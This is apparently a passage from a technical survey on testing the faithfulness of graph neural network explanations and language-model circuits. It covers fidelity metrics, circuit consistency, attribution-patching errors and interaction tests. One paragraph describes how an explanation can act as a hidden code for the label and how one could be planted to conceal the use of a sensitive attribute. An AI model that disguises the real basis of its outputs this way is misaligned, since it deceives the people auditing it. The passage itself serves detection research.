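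| Test graphs | Network | Replace or delete | Delete only |
|---|---|---|---|
| like the training data | LECI | 81 | 82 |
| like the training data | GSAT | 78 | 84 |
| like the training data | CIGA | 65 | 73 |
| unlike the training data | LECI | 83 | 88 |
| unlike the training data | GSAT | 76 | 79 |
| unlike the training data | CIGA | 85 | 86 |

The leader changes in both halves of the table. Some of these changes could be chance, since the standard deviations reach 9 points, but the mathematical result doesn't depend on these runs.

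Fid+ has a more basic fault in that it doesn't penalize explanations for including irrelevant edges. In a chain of nodes, a one-layer network can use only the first node's neighbour to classify the first node. The ideal explanation contains just the edge between them, while an explanation with every edge in the chain is mostly irrelevant. Removing either explanation cuts the first node off from its neighbour, so both get the same fid+. Azzolin and colleagues suggest deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation instead. If only one edge matters and the test deletes one edge at random, an explanation of two edges loses the important one half the time, while an explanation of ten loses it a tenth of the time. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the robust version of fid+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while their own measure fell from 54 to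 34.

In a self-explaining graph neural network, one part selects a subgraph as the explanation, and another part predicts the label from it. The selected subgraph can act as a code for the label instead of showing the reason for it. Suppose the first part recognises mutagenic molecules by their nitro groups but passes on a single carbon atom for "mutagenic" and a single hydrogen atom for "harmless". The second part can then label every molecule correctly, but the explanation for a mutagenic molecule is a carbon atom. The carbon atom is even sufficient, because the network gives the same answer when it receives only that atom. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations unrelated to the real reasons can arise in ordinary training, and that someone could plant them to hide the use of a sensitive attribute. The paper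 proposes a measure that flags such explanations.

### Evidence from language models

The same questions apply to circuits inside a network, and the most extensive recent tests concern language models. Li and Subramani (2026) asked in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* whether a circuit is consistent, meaning that the same parts matter on different examples of a task, and whether it is specific to that task. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, using 1,000 examples per task to find circuits and 200 others to test them.

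For each example, they kept the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of the examples. They did this for large components (attention heads and the small neural network in each layer, called an MLP block) and again for the individual neurons in those blocks. They scored the parts with both EAP-IG, the averaged-gradient method described earlier, and RelP, which uses relevance propagation.

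| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The large components were consistent across examples but hardly specific to the task, since removing the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage as removing the right one. The neurons were specific, but most of those that mattered for one example didn't matter for the others. In a preliminary test on one model, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons, so using them as the units doesn't obviously solve the problem.

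These circuits could still pass an ordinary test of necessity. Li and Subramani compared removing each circuit with removing a random set of the same size and mix of component types, and on most tasks removing the circuit had a larger effect. The circuits also depended heavily on the scoring method. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, measured as the number of shared parts divided by the total number of distinct parts in the two circuits. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

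Neither result transfers directly to GNNs, since standard GNNs have no separate attention heads and reuse each neuron at every node, but the doubts about method still apply. *MINAR* averages its scores over many pairs of graphs, and an average can't show whether the same connections matter on each graph. *MINAR* also found that related algorithms share parts of their circuits, but Li and Subramani found large overlaps even between unrelated tasks, so shared parts are weak evidence of a shared algorithm. A stronger test would be to remove the circuit for one algorithm and measure the damage to all seven algorithms.

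The scores used to select a circuit can be wrong. Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching's estimates with the true effect of each replacement in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the full spread of effects, depending on the model and task. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its true effect on a task about names, but its estimated effect was 4.4 times too small and ranked 27th, so keeping only the top 20 heads by estimated effect would have left it out.

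To find such cases, Zhang and Wang calculate how fast the gradient itself changes along the replacement. If δ is the change in a component's activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score, their warning score is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |first-order estimate|).

Half the numerator is the size of the first correction that the estimate leaves out. An R near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate. The misranked head had an R of 1.32, and adding the correction moved it up to 12th. In a larger test on another model, flagging estimates with an R above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. The correction can also overshoot. On one task it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and splitting the replacement into five smaller steps brought it down to 18%.

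This remedy is less promising for GNNs with ReLUs because it relies on smooth curvature, and a ReLU has none except at its corner. For example, suppose t and h are both replaced with 0 in the "and" score, ReLU(t + h − 1), on a graph with both motifs. The gradient estimate is a drop of 2, but the true drop is 1. All second derivatives at the starting point are 0, so R is 0 and the estimate appears reliable even though it is wrong. For a short list of candidate features, running the actual replacement is safer, and it takes little compute when the network is small.

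Even exact scores for single components would not show how the components combine. Zhang and Wang note that replacing several components together adds a term for each pair, which single replacements miss. These terms don't affect the ranking of individual components, but they contain the information about combinations. The number of runs needed to calculate them all grows with the square of the number of components.

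### Checks for a claim about a combination

Suppose someone claims that a GNN scores a graph highly because it detects both a triangle and a hexagon. Testing this requires measuring the score on the same graph with both internal features in place, with each one removed alone, and with both removed. If the scores are 2.0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the interaction is 2.0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.4, and most of the score depends on having both features. These results rule out the possibility that either feature is present but unused. They also rule out an "or" or a simple sum, which removing both features together could not do on its own. The test should be repeated on graphs that vary in their other features, since a third motif can reverse an interaction. Removing a feature should mean setting it to a value it takes on real graphs, so that the result doesn't come from an unrealistic activation.

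An interaction of 1.4 means little if almost any two disturbances produce one that large. To check for this, the same test can be run on random pairs of other directions at the same layer, changed by the same amount at the same number of nodes. Matching only the number of features is not enough, because the controls may be barely active, as they were in the GraphCast study. In the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a few established methods did worse than random edge scores on some datasets. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) compared the explanations of self-explaining networks with random subgraphs. According to Azzolin and colleagues, the networks seemed more faithful to the random subgraphs than to their own explanations. Testing an unrelated task is also useful, because equal damage to both tasks suggests that the features are not specific to the one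 being explained.

Repeated training rules out an accident of one run, but what it tests depends on what the researcher retrains. Refitting the explanation method on the same network tests the method. Zhao and colleagues did this over five runs and counted how many edges differed between the explanations. Training a new sparse autoencoder, as in the work on cyclone features, tests whether the features depend on one dictionary. Retraining the GNN tests whether the task tends to produce the same combination of features. If a second GNN uses a different rule, the explanation of the first may still be right, but it applies only to that network. Neurons have no fixed order across runs, so researchers have to match features by what they respond to and how they affect the output.

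The last check is to predict the network's answers on new graphs for which rival explanations give different predictions, and to write the predictions down before running the network. For "triangle and hexagon", the graph with two triangles and no hexagon is one such graph. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) used its explanation of a shape-classifying network to predict that the network would misclassify a graph as a wheel if several triangles shared a corner. Such tests rule out explanations that fit only because the original dataset had no graphs that could distinguish them from their rivals. The new graphs should be made of parts that the network has seen in training, since a failure on a completely unfamiliar graph would not show which explanation was wrong.
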